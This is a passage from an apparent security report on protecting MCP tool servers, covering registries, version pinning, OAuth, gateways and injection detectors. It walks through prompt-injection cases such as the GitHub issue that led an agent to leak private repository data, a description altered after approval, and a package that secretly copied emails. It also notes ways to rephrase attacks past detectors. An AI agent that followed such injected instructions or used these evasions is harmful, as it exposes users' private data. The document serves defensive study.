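The MCP project launched the MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers, in September 2025. Its launch post, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes the entries as "self-reported information" from the people who maintain the servers. Each entry contains a server's name, a description, and instructions for finding and starting it. The server's code stays on npm, PyPI or another store, or on the operator's own machines.

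According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, every server name in the registry begins with a GitHub account or a web domain, and the publisher must prove control of it. An impostor therefore couldn't list a server under Postmark's domain but could still list `postmark-mcp` under a personal GitHub account, and users would have to notice the difference.

The registry leaves security scanning of server code to the package stores and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, often after a report from the community, but they generally keep servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed entry stays readable through the registry's API with the status "deleted", so a marketplace has to act on that status to remove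 the server from its own list.

Errico and colleagues worry that a listing gives users a false sense of security. OX Security's test of 11 MCP registries supports this concern: nine accepted a harmless stand-in for a malicious server. OX Security still advises people to install only from official directories. This may reduce impersonation, but a directory that verifies names doesn't protect users from a developer who publishes malware under their own name. The project intends the registry as a data source for marketplaces and companies' private catalogues, which can apply stricter rules.

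### Finding the servers already in use

A company can't control servers it doesn't know about. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with its version, patch history and known security problems. When OSV listed `postmark-mcp` as malicious, a company with such an inventory could have looked up who had version 1.0.16 instead of having to search its computers or email logs. An inventory can help a company stop the theft sooner, though it doesn't prevent it.

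Employees install servers without telling anyone, so the NSA also recommends regular network scans to find servers that are unapproved or outdated, require no login, or have unrestricted internet connections. The agency advises comparing each scan with the last because servers can move between ports, the numbered entry points through which programs accept network traffic.

Network scans miss a typical local server because it exchanges text directly with the host and opens no port. They also miss a remote server that an employee connects to a personal Claude account, because it doesn't run on the company's network. To find local servers, the company has to examine the computers themselves, including the hosts' configuration files and the list of running programs. To find remote ones, it can check which outside applications have permission to use its mail and document accounts.

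### Approved lists and code review

With an inventory, a company can decide which servers to allow. Errico and colleagues propose a private registry that offers only reviewed servers, combined with a block on direct installation from npm, PyPI and public catalogues. The block is essential because people could otherwise ignore the registry. Some hosts can enforce the company's decision themselves. *Model Context Protocol Registry* notes that a company can point GitHub Copilot at a registry and restrict its developers to the servers listed there.

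An approved list can also apply to individual tools. Errico and colleagues counted more than 90 tools in GitHub's official server, for tasks ranging from reading pull requests to deleting files, and most users need only some of them. If the server adds a tool later, that tool should be blocked until an administrator has reviewed it, and the user should be told why.

The NSA recommends that companies review MCP servers using their strictest code audit and prefer supported projects, because many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. Errico and colleagues also recommend scanning for malware and embedded passwords, and checking every package the server depends on.

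Reviewers have to examine the package that users will install. Someone who assessed `postmark-mcp` by reading Postmark's GitHub repository would have found clean code, because the malicious line existed only in the npm copy. Comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 on npm would have revealed it. Customers of a remote server usually can't inspect its code, and even if the operator shares it, they have to trust that the server is running the same code.

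### Fixed versions

Approving one version of a server doesn't ensure that the next is safe, so Errico and colleagues recommend pinning, where every computer installs one exact version until the company has reviewed a newer one. A company that had pinned `postmark-mcp` at 1.0.15 would have kept out the line of code that stole emails, even if nobody there had suspected the developer. The pin should also cover the packages a server depends on, because a malicious update to one of them can do the same damage.

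Pinning a version keeps its flaws as well as its behaviour. Version 0.14.1 of MCP Inspector fixed the flaw that Lumelsky reported, but GitLab lists another, CVE-2025-58444, in every version before 0.16.6. A team that pinned 0.14.1 would have remained exposed to this second flaw, which has a severity of 8.8.

A company therefore has to review updates quickly enough to install security fixes in time. If it has approved 40 servers and each is updated every two weeks, it has 20 updates to review a week. If its reviewers can manage only ten, it must either install some updates without review or delay some fixes. Approving fewer servers is probably the most practical answer. The company can also give priority to updates that fix a published flaw, which is one reason the NSA wants organisations to follow vulnerability announcements.

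### Fingerprints of tool descriptions

A version number doesn't cover text that a server sends while it is running. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, recommends treating tool descriptions as code, with the same review, version history and monitoring. Software can do the monitoring with a fingerprint, a short value calculated from a longer text:

f = H(name, description, input schema)

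H is a cryptographic hash function, so its output will almost certainly change if even one character of the input changes. When someone approves a tool, the host calculates and stores its fingerprint, f. The host recalculates f each time the server sends its tool list. If the value has changed, the host should withhold the tool from the model until someone has compared the old and new text. The fingerprint should cover the parameter descriptions, which are part of the schema. A separate fingerprint can cover the server's general instructions.

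This check would have caught the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration before the model read it. It detects only changes to the text, so a description that was hostile from the start would pass. Honest developers also reword their descriptions, and if most alerts come from harmless edits, people may stop reading them.

Some companies sell monitoring services, such as PolicyLayer, which checks npm for new versions every ten minutes, and PyPI and GitHub every hour. It also contacts live remote servers hourly and rescans them if their tools have changed. Such a service can warn many customers at once, but an agent may read a new description before the next check. PolicyLayer also connects without a login, so it could miss a description that a server shows only to particular users. A check in the host avoids both problems because it examines the text that the model is about to receive.

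### Testing the controls against three cases

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity checks and supply-chain failures as separate threats. The cases in the table show why a company needs controls for both.

| Control | `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 | WhatsApp case: description changed after approval | GitHub case: hostile issue in a public repository |
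|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory with versions | Helps find affected computers afterwards | Helps find affected users afterwards | No effect |
| Approved list of servers | Blocks the package unless the company approved an earlier version and allows updates | Blocks the server unless the company approved it | No effect |
| Code review of each version | Would probably find the added line | Could find the second description if the reviewer has the code | No effect |
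| Fixed version | Blocks the update | No effect if the approved code already contains both descriptions | No effect |
| Fingerprint of descriptions | No alarm if only the code changed | Raises an alarm | No effect |

No single control fully covers both of the first two cases. Fingerprints don't detect the email theft, and pinning the version may not catch the changed description. Using both makes it much harder for a server to change unnoticed, but the operator of a remote server can still alter its code without changing the text it sends to the host.

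Checking a server's publisher, version and tool descriptions would not have stopped any of the four steps in the GitHub leak, because GitHub's genuine server would have passed. A list of approved tools could have stopped the third step only if it had excluded every tool that can write to a public repository.

The NSA warns against trusting a tool's output just because someone has vetted the tool. The permissions that the user's login gives the agent largely determine what it can do after reading that output.

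## Logins, tokens and permissions

A remote tool server can't detect whether a call came from the user's request or from an instruction that someone planted in the agent's context. It can check only the credential that arrives with the call. MCP's login rules govern who can obtain that credential, which server accepts it and what it allows.

### How a client gets permission

A user could give an agent the password to a document service, but the agent would then have all of the user's access until the user changed the password. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string of characters that carries limited permissions and can expire. Under the rules that Model Context Protocol sets for remote servers, a separate authorization server handles the sign-in, and the exchange has five steps:

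1. The client sends the tool server a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and replies with the address of a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client registers with the authorization server. It identifies itself and gives a redirect address, where the user's browser should deliver the result of the sign-in.
3. The client opens the authorization server's page in the browser. The user signs in there, so the client never handles the password, and then approves or refuses the permissions that the client wants.
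4. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the tool server checks it each time.

A token's scope is the set of actions it allows, such as `files:read`. Its audience is the server that should accept it. A token with the scope `files:read` and the document server as its audience can't be used to edit files or open a mailbox on another server. But anyone who steals it can read the files until it expires, because the server doesn't check who is using it.

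The one-time code needs extra protection, since another program may be able to intercept it on its way through the browser. Before opening the browser, the client makes up a random secret, v, and sends the authorization server only

c = H(v)

H is a cryptographic hash function, so nobody can feasibly work out v from c. To exchange the code for a token, the client has to send v itself, and the authorization server checks that H(v) equals c, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. This technique is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).

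### How the rules changed

MCP's first version, from November 2024, had no login requirements for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the next three versions added them.

The March 2025 version adopted OAuth 2.1 and required clients to use PKCE. OAuth gave developers a common login method, and PKCE meant that an intercepted authorization code was no longer enough to get a token. The version also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself with an authorization server it hasn't used before. MCP needed something like this because any host may connect to any server, and nobody can register every combination by hand.

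In June 2025, a new version of the MCP specification tied each token to one server. The client now has to name the intended server when it requests a token, and each server has to reject tokens issued for any other. Without that check, if a company's authorization server issued tokens for both a mail server and a weather server, whoever ran the weather server could take a user's token and present it to the mail server.

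Dynamic registration had its own weakness, because an authorization server could let anyone register anonymously, under any name and with any redirect address. The November 2025 version therefore made a new method, the Client ID Metadata Document, the preferred method. The client's identifier is a web address from which the authorization server fetches a document with the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. An impostor can't publish such a document on someone else's domain.

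The new method protects desktop applications less well. They usually receive the one-time code at an address on the user's computer, and Model Context Protocol warns that the document can't prove which program is listening there. A malicious program could therefore pose as a trusted one, and the user would see the trusted program's name on the consent page. Authorization servers must show the user the host name in the redirect address, and should add a warning if the address is local.

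The July 2026 version dealt with mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one of a client's authorization servers tries to make the client send that server a code issued by an honest one. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the secret along with the code. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client now has to compare the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded before opening the browser. It must also keep separate registration credentials for each authorization server. The issuer check has a gap because authorization servers are encouraged but not required to name themselves in responses. If a server has never announced that it includes its name, the client accepts a response without one.

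The same version formally deprecated dynamic registration, though the method will keep working for at least a year. The login itself remains optional.

New rules also take effect only when developers adopt them. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, found in April 2026 that 89.4% of the services it could read reported the March 2025 version of MCP, and fewer than 2% reported either of the two later ones. The scanner's settings may have affected this result, because under the old handshake a server normally responded with the version the client requested, if it supported that version.

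### State handles

Until July 2026, a server could give a client a session ID to link its requests. An attacker who obtained the ID might be able to take over the session. The new version of the protocol has no sessions or session IDs. A server that needs to remember something between calls creates a state handle, such as a shopping cart number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument in its next call.

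Suppose a shop's server creates cart 1042 for one customer. If the server opens the cart for anyone who supplies that number, another customer can read or change the order by guessing it. Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends long random handles, which are hard to guess, and storing the cart under a combined key:

user ID : handle

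The server should take the user ID from the verified token and never from the call's arguments, which the caller controls. That way, a different user who sends the same handle gets nothing.

Randomness doesn't protect a handle that leaks. In the release announcement, the Model Context Protocol maintainers describe it as an advantage that the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. But this also puts the handle in the context, where it can leak by any route that other private data can. If the server checks the caller's identity, a stranger who obtains the handle still can't use it.

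The check requires each user to have their own login. A server that has no login, or that gives a whole company the same fixed key, can't distinguish one caller from another. The check also doesn't help when the user's own agent has followed an injected instruction, because the handle and the token then belong to the same person.

### How many servers have no login

Researchers have published several counts of MCP servers on the public internet. They measured different things, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

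| Count | Date | What it covers | Total | Without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsight | Published December 2025 | Exposed servers with no authorization | About 1,000 | All |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Services readable without a login | 12,520 | All |
| Censys | 6 May 2026 | The same scan, eight days later | Over 21,000 | All |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Live servers, with or without a login | 7,973 | 3,233 |
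| *Exposed by Design*, third scan | 21 July 2026 | Servers that completed an MCP handshake | 464 | 106 |

The first count comes from the security company Bitsight, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The later Censys totals are much higher, but they do not measure how fast the number of servers grew. Censys began scanning only on 24 April 2026, so its totals probably jumped over the following days because the scanner was finding more of the servers that already existed.

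Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, then sent each one an MCP handshake. Of the 7,973 live servers they found, 40.55% had no login, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a fixed token or key. They counted each combination of network address and port once. Censys counted services, and one network address in its data hosted 177 of them. This difference helps explain why Censys found more open servers than Zhou and colleagues found in total.

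*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes four scans in July 2026 that used eleven sources, including package stores and server directories. The scans confirmed about 640 different servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them for weaknesses. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, although Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated. In the one scan that recorded whether servers required a credential, only 106 of 464 (23%) offered their tools without one. The tests also left out servers that refused requests without a login, so the sample underrepresents servers with the strictest logins.

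The news article *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports a much larger count by Censys that covers more than MCP. Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. The count covers 44 products, and nearly 114,000 of the systems ran the automation platform n8n.

### What the open servers contain

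Many of the open servers are experiments. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample and judged most to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. In the Censys data, 1,141 services offered no tools or other capabilities, and 69 were named "weather", a common tutorial project. One server seemed to publish a company's production settings, including many access keys, but it was probably a decoy to attract attackers or a made-up test.

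Around 90 services in the same data advertised tools with names such as `run_command`. Censys did not call any of the tools, so it is unknown how many services would have run a stranger's command. Some may ask for a key only when a client calls a tool.

A few of the open servers are real and sensitive. Zhou and colleagues found one connected to a company's customer database. Its operators meant it for internal use but gave it no login, so anyone who could reach it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. This exposure did not depend on prompt injection or on a model misbehaving.

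Open servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later, but only nine of the 41 rated most dangerous had. Padilla suggests that the dangerous ones last longer because people rely on them for real work. The numbers are small, but if that is right, the share of demonstration servers in a scan makes the risk look lower than it is.

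Padilla blames the defaults more than individual developers. A server set up the usual way has no login, and a hosting service can put it online within minutes. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis once had similar defaults, and their users exposed large amounts of data before the defaults changed. Padilla proposes that MCP's development kits require OAuth for remote servers unless the developer switches it off. The operator of a public weather server would have to change one setting, which seems a small inconvenience for preventing a case like the customer database.

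### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Having a login doesn't guarantee that it works properly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth for nine types of flaw, and every server had at least one. The most common were:

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| The client can leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 |
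| The consent page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 |
| The server accepts a redirect address that the client never registered | 28 |

The first flaw lets an attacker register a client and send someone a link to the genuine sign-in page. If the person approves, the authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who can then use the person's account through the tool server. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the exchange and knows the secret. A consent page that showed the redirect address would give a careful user a chance to notice the attack. The researchers confirmed the flaws using only their own accounts. Their reports led to nine CVE entries, seven of them for open registration.

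The study reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335. The larger problem is how the 119 servers were chosen. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, only 1,118 offered dynamic registration, and the researchers tested only servers from this group because the others would have needed manual registration. They then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work and 316 with strict company access controls. The sample therefore includes only servers with the riskiest registration method and leaves out many of the best protected.

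Every server had at least one flaw, but flaws are also common in ordinary OAuth services. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 such services left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP seems to have inherited this problem and made it worse by encouraging open registration. The move to metadata documents should help, but only after servers stop accepting the old method.

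### When a tool server logs in to another service

Many tool servers connect agents to another service. A server for a note-taking app, for example, needs one token from the agent's client and must then log in to the app itself. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 servers they studied. It creates two more ways for a login to fail.

As a shortcut, a developer may have the tool server forward the client's token to a second service. The Model Context Protocol forbids this practice, called token passthrough, and requires the tool server to obtain a separate token for that service. If a tool server accepts and forwards tokens meant for other servers, an attacker with a stolen token can use the tool server as a relay. The second service may also apply the wrong limits and log the wrong caller, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

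The other failure is a form of the confused deputy problem. It can occur when a tool server logs in to a second service with the same client ID for every user and client. When a user first approves the connection, the second service stores a cookie in the browser so that it needn't ask again. An attacker then registers a new client with the tool server and persuades the user to open a link. The second service recognises the tool server's ID and the cookie, and skips its consent page. The attacker's client gets access through a permission the user gave for a different client.

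To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires the tool server to show its own consent page for each new client before contacting the second service. The page must name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the result. This resembles the fix Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler, because the deputy has to keep track of whose authority it is using for each request.

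### Permissions broader than the task

A token for the right server can still grant too much access. An attacker who steals a token that covers every file and database can reach all of them. Revoking such a token also interrupts everything else that depends on it, so its owner may be slow to revoke it.

The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions, mainly for reading, and adding others when an operation requires them. If a client with read-only access tries to change a file, the server rejects the request and returns the name of the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to approve a broader token. This approval request may also help against prompt injection, since a user who asked for a summary might wonder why the agent needs write access.

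Two other Model Context Protocol rules can instead broaden a client's permissions. The first is that if a server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client can't know what each server's scopes mean, so the user and the authorization server should decide. This works only if the list is short, and many developers may be tempted to list everything the server can do. The second rule is that when a client needs another scope, it should also request the earlier ones again, so that other tasks don't lose access. Permissions that a user granted for one afternoon's work can therefore remain in later tokens.

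Scopes also tend to describe kinds of action. For example, `files:read` allows an agent to read files but doesn't specify which ones. To keep an agent that works on one folder or code repository out of another, the service has to offer narrower permissions and enforce them on every call.

### What a narrower login would have changed at GitHub

In the GitHub leak, the agent used the owner's valid token, so it would have passed every login check. Censys cites the case to show that authentication alone doesn't remove the risk.

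Narrower permissions would have made a difference. The table shows what four kinds of access would have allowed at the second and third steps if the agent had still followed the instructions in the issue.

| Access | Step 2: read private repositories | Step 3: write to the public repository | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repositories, read and write | Allowed | Allowed | The private data becomes public |
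| Only the public repository | Refused | Allowed | The agent can write a pull request, but without data from the private repositories |
| Only one private repository | Allowed for that one | Refused | The agent can't put what it reads in the public repository |
| All repositories, read-only | Allowed | Refused | The agent can't publish through GitHub, but another connected tool might send the data out |

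Limiting the token to one repository therefore stops the leak, whichever repository the user chooses. The agent may still read the attacker's issue, since anyone can read a public repository, but it can't both read a private repository and write to a public one. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, provided the agent has no other way to use the owner's account, such as a tool that runs commands on a computer where the owner is already logged in.

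Limiting a token to one repository at a time is inconvenient. A developer who works on ten repositories would need ten tokens, or would have to change the token's access between tasks, and many people will probably choose one broad token instead. Some tasks, such as moving a bug fix from a private repository to a public one, also require a token that can read the first and write to the second. Permissions alone don't let the server distinguish a pull request that contains the bug fix from one that contains the owner's salary.

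Short-lived tokens would not have helped much here. They limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but an agent following an injected instruction can finish the theft within minutes, while its token is still valid.

### The OWASP list of MCP risks

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications, is preparing a similar list for MCP. Going by the descriptions in the beta version of its *MCP Top 10*, fewer than eight of the ten risks lie outside the text that the model reads. Some accounts put the number at eight, which would suggest that ordinary security work can deal with most of the risks.

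| Risk | Where the weakness lies |
|---|---|
| MCP01: Token mismanagement and secret exposure | Both: poor storage of credentials, which an attacker may extract through prompt injection |
| MCP02: Privilege escalation via scope creep | Outside the text: permissions that grow over time |
| MCP03: Tool poisoning | In the text |
| MCP04: Software supply chain attacks | Outside the text: a compromised package |
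| MCP05: Command injection and execution | Both: untrusted text that ends up in a command |
| MCP06: Prompt injection via contextual payloads | In the text |
| MCP07: Insufficient authentication and authorization | Outside the text: missing or weak identity checks |
| MCP08: Lack of audit and telemetry | Outside the text: missing logs |
| MCP09: Shadow MCP servers | Outside the text: servers that nobody approved |
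| MCP10: Context injection and over-sharing | In the text: one task's data remains in the context of another |

Five risks lie clearly outside the text, three concern the text itself, and two involve both. Counting the mixed ones as outside gives seven. To reach eight, one would also have to leave out MCP10, which OWASP defines in terms of the model's working memory. (The categories in *Exposed by Design* have similar labels but come from Padilla's own list, where weak authentication is MCP08.)

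The number of categories also does not measure how often each risk leads to harm, and a single attack can involve several risks. In the GitHub case, an injected instruction (MCP06) could expose private data because the agent had broader permissions than its task required (MCP02).

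## Gateways that inspect and log tool traffic

Logins and permissions don't reveal whether an agent is sending the wrong data in a permitted call. To inspect the calls, a company can connect its agents' hosts to a gateway, a service that passes each call to the right tool server and returns the result. The company can then apply one set of rules to all its agents and keep one record of what they did.

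### One call through a gateway

Suppose a developer's agent tries to open a pull request on a public repository, as in the third step of the GitHub leak. A gateway could handle the call in six steps:

1. Identify the caller: The gateway verifies the token and looks up the employee and team it belongs to.
2. Check the tool: It looks up whether the company lets that team use this tool on this server.
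3. Examine the arguments: It compares them with the tool's schema and with the company's own rules, such as a list of repositories that agents may write to. It may also scan the text for passwords or personal data.
4. Forward the call: It sends the call to GitHub's server with a separate credential, since MCP forbids passing on the client's own token.
5. Examine the result: It may scan the server's reply for injected instructions, and shorten or withhold it.
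6. Write the log: It records the call, the result and its own decision. Refused calls need an entry too, because they may be the first sign of an attack.

A gateway can also filter the tool lists that servers send. If it removes the tools that a team is not allowed to use, those tools' descriptions never enter the model's context.

### Tool names in the request headers

Until July 2026, a gateway had to read the body of every MCP message to learn which tool the agent was calling. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that changed this, ordinary network equipment could not apply rules to particular tools without reading the body.

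Each HTTP request now repeats the key facts in its headers, the short labelled lines before the body. `Mcp-Method` gives the type of request, such as `tools/call`, and `Mcp-Name` gives the tool's name. Most load balancers, rate limiters and web firewalls can act on headers, so a company may be able to block a tool with equipment it already owns. The gateway still has to decrypt the connection, because the headers are encrypted too.

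Stating the tool's name in both the header and the body creates a new risk. A malicious client could put `search` in the header and `delete_file` in the body, so that the gateway approves one tool and the server runs the other. Servers must therefore reject any request in which the two names differ. Servers on older versions of MCP don't compare the names, so a gateway that relies on headers should refuse requests that use those versions. Since many operators are slow to upgrade, most gateways will probably have to keep reading bodies for some time.

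A server can also ask clients to copy chosen arguments into headers. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, the header for a database tool call contains the region where the query should run, so the gateway can route or limit calls by region. Model Context Protocol forbids trusting these values for security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have chosen them. It also advises developers not to put passwords or personal data in these headers, since every intermediary can read and may log them.

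### Fixed rules

Some of a gateway's checks are deterministic, meaning the same call under the same conditions always gets the same result. Examples include barring a team from a tool and limiting calls to ten a minute. A reviewer can test these rules in advance, and the wording of an injection can't change how the software applies them. The NSA also recommends checking each call for missing fields, out-of-range values and excessive size.

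Such rules stop only what someone thought to forbid. A limit of ten calls a minute would slow an agent copying a whole mailbox, but it would not have stopped the GitHub leak, which needed only a few calls. A rule limiting the agent to one repository would have stopped the leak, and so would a narrower token.

Narrow rules can also block legitimate work. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a 2026 study of security rules for MCP-style systems, derived permissions from a reference solution to each task and found that strict permissions of this kind can rule out other acceptable solutions. For example, if the reference solution books one meeting room, a strict rule might stop the agent from booking another when the first is taken.

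### Scanning tool descriptions

Content scanning estimates whether a text contains an injection or private data, so it misses some hostile text and flags some harmless text.

Shaikh and Montaruli recommend running three checks when a host or gateway first loads a tool. The checks look for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters and wording that resembles an instruction. To measure missed attacks and false alarms, the researchers ran the checks on the descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

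| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Harmless descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like wording | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| Over 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

The first check accounted for every detection. The 25 scenarios that got through either put the hostile text somewhere other than the description or disguised it, for instance by phrasing it as a policy statement or writing it in another language. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server, as honest developers do when they advise the model to use that tool instead. Shadowing attacks also mention other tools, so a stricter pattern would probably flag more attacks and more harmless descriptions.

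Suppose a company scans a catalogue of 1,000 tools, ten of which are hostile. At these rates, the scan would flag four of the hostile tools, miss the other six, and raise about 71 false alarms. Checking every alarm at five minutes each would take a little over six hours, which is manageable if the company rescans only descriptions whose fingerprints change.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With 125 descriptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 13% of harmless tools. The true uncertainty is larger because descriptions from the same server tend to resemble each other.

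Cisco's mcp-scanner, which is widely available, did worse in another test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 15.9% of the attacks that took effect when run on servers the researchers had tampered with. The attacks it missed used reworded injections or changed only the server's code, which a scanner of descriptions doesn't read. Scanners can also raise false alarms. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that Cisco AI Defense, which uses a language model to judge descriptions, labelled some tools unsafe merely because they were powerful. Both teams had some interest in these results, since each was presenting a rival detection method, and five of the six researchers on the first paper work for Amazon Web Services, which sells a gateway.

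### Scanning tool results

In the GitHub leak, the attacker's text was in a tool's result, so a scan of tool descriptions would have missed it. Developers increasingly screen results with detectors, small models trained to recognise injections. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 of them at a Japanese research institute that does not sell detectors.

Liu used AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks of simulated office and customer-service tasks. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attacker or model involved, so that the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then inserted published attacks in places where an outsider could write, such as a calendar entry or a seller's product name, and replayed the calls.

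At their default settings, the detectors flagged anywhere from none to 93% of the harmless results. PIGuard gave its maximum score to the message "Password updated." A false alarm like this usually stops the user's task. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of results, and a task needs k results, the share of harmless tasks it stops is

1 − (1 − f)^k

provided that the errors are independent. With f = 1% and 20 calls, the detector stops about 18% of harmless tasks. The formula fits Liu's measurements fairly well. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the AgentDojo results, and the tasks had 3.5 results on average, so the formula predicts that it would stop about 71% of tasks. The measured figure was 69.1%.

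To compare detection rates more fairly, Liu adjusted each detector until it flagged only 1% of harmless results. The table shows six of the 15 detectors.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped, default setting | AgentDojo injections caught at 1% false alarms | τ-bench injections caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
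| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

A buyer relying on a third benchmark, BIPIA, would have chosen the wrong product. PIGuard ranked first on it, catching 95.1% of injections to Horizon-Labs's 37.7%, but PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The Horizon-Labs training data that Liu could check shared no text with the benchmarks, though it did include injections planted in documents and tool results, where agents encounter them. Liu advises companies to test detectors on their own agents' tool results.

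Even the best detectors would give a large company many false alarms to review. If 500 employees each prompt 40 tool calls a day, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 200 harmless results daily. If ten results a day contain injections and the detector catches eight, fewer than one alarm in 25 is real. Liu's study also used only fixed, published attacks and left out commercial detectors available only through an online service. An attacker who knows which detector a company uses can rephrase the text until it passes.

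### Scanning for private data

A gateway can also search the arguments of each tool call for private data before they are sent. Companies have long used data-loss prevention software to search outgoing email and uploads for confidential material, and the NSA recommends it for MCP traffic bound for outside services.

Like GitHub's own scan for secrets, these searches work best on data with a fixed format, so they would probably have missed the salary in the GitHub leak. They can also fail if the agent has translated, summarised or encoded the data. Even a correct match may not be a reason to block the transfer, because a customer's address belongs in a message to a courier but not in a public repository.

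### How gateway design affects attacks

Gateways differ in how they present tools to the model, and this alone can change how often attacks succeed. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways in their default settings. Four put every available tool into the model's context, while the other three give the model a few search tools to find the ones it needs.

With GPT-5.4, attacks through tools or outside data succeeded 47.2% of the time on average under the first design and 30.9% under the second. The agents completed nearly the same share of ordinary tasks, 87.2% and 85.1%. Almost all of the difference in attack success came from attacks placed in tools. In the second design, the model has to search for tools, and a hostile description reaches the context only if a search returns it. The design made no clear difference to attacks in outside data, such as the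 issue in the GitHub leak.

With an older model, GPT-5.1, attacks on the search design succeeded only 19.6% of the time, but the agents also completed just 47.5% of ordinary tasks, so some attacks probably failed because the agents couldn't use the tools properly rather than because the design blocked them. Zheng and colleagues ran each test once, with 150 attacks of this kind per gateway, so differences of a few percentage points between products mean little. They also tested only default settings, which don't include the access rules a company would write for itself.

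### Calls that never reach the gateway

Traffic between a host and a local server never passes through a network gateway. The new headers don't help, because they exist only in HTTP requests. Every server in Shaikh and Montaruli's study ran locally, so such a gateway could not have inspected any of the servers' hostile descriptions. A company can move some local servers to a machine behind the gateway, but a server that works with files on an employee's laptop has to run on that laptop.

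Many hosts also have built-in tools for running commands, reading files and fetching web pages, and these don't use MCP. King and colleagues recorded 4,047 agent sessions, including attacks through files, web pages and saved memory. Of these sessions, 2,068 had no MCP server for a scanner to examine. That share depends on how the researchers built their collection and doesn't measure how often such attacks occur, but it shows how much an MCP gateway can miss.

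A gateway also can't monitor what a server does after receiving a call. It would have logged a correct request to `postmark-mcp` to send an email, but not the hidden copy that the server then sent.

When a model writes a program that makes several tool calls, only the final output returns to the conversation, so the user doesn't see the individual calls. A gateway can still inspect and record each one, provided the host sends them through it.

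### Permitted calls made for a bad reason

Calls that break no rule are the hardest to stop. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found that per-call permissions don't reveal sensitive content that an agent sends as an ordinary argument to an approved destination. For example, a support agent that is allowed to email customers may follow an injected instruction to include another customer's details.

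Checking calls one at a time also misses harmful combinations. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which analyses how MCP tools interact, notes that a server can validate every tool separately and still allow unsafe behaviour when one tool uses another's output. In the GitHub leak, reading a private repository and writing to a public one could each have passed a gateway's checks.

A gateway that kept a record of the first of those calls could have blocked the second, for instance under Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session. The gateway needs a way to identify which calls belong together to apply such a rule. MCP has had no session ID since July 2026, so the host has to supply some other label.

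### What the log has to contain

An investigator needs the same label to reconstruct an incident. The July Model Context Protocol specification describes how a request can carry a trace identifier in OpenTelemetry format, a common standard for monitoring software. If the host gives all the calls in one task the same identifier, and the gateway and servers record it, an investigator can combine their logs.

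The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus a cryptographic hash of the result where feasible. The table fills in these fields and a few others for the GitHub leak.

| Field | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| User, host and agent | Whose access the agent used, and from which application |
| Time and trace identifier | That the calls belonged to one task, and their order |
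| Server, tool and description fingerprint | That the agent used GitHub's genuine server and that its descriptions had not changed |
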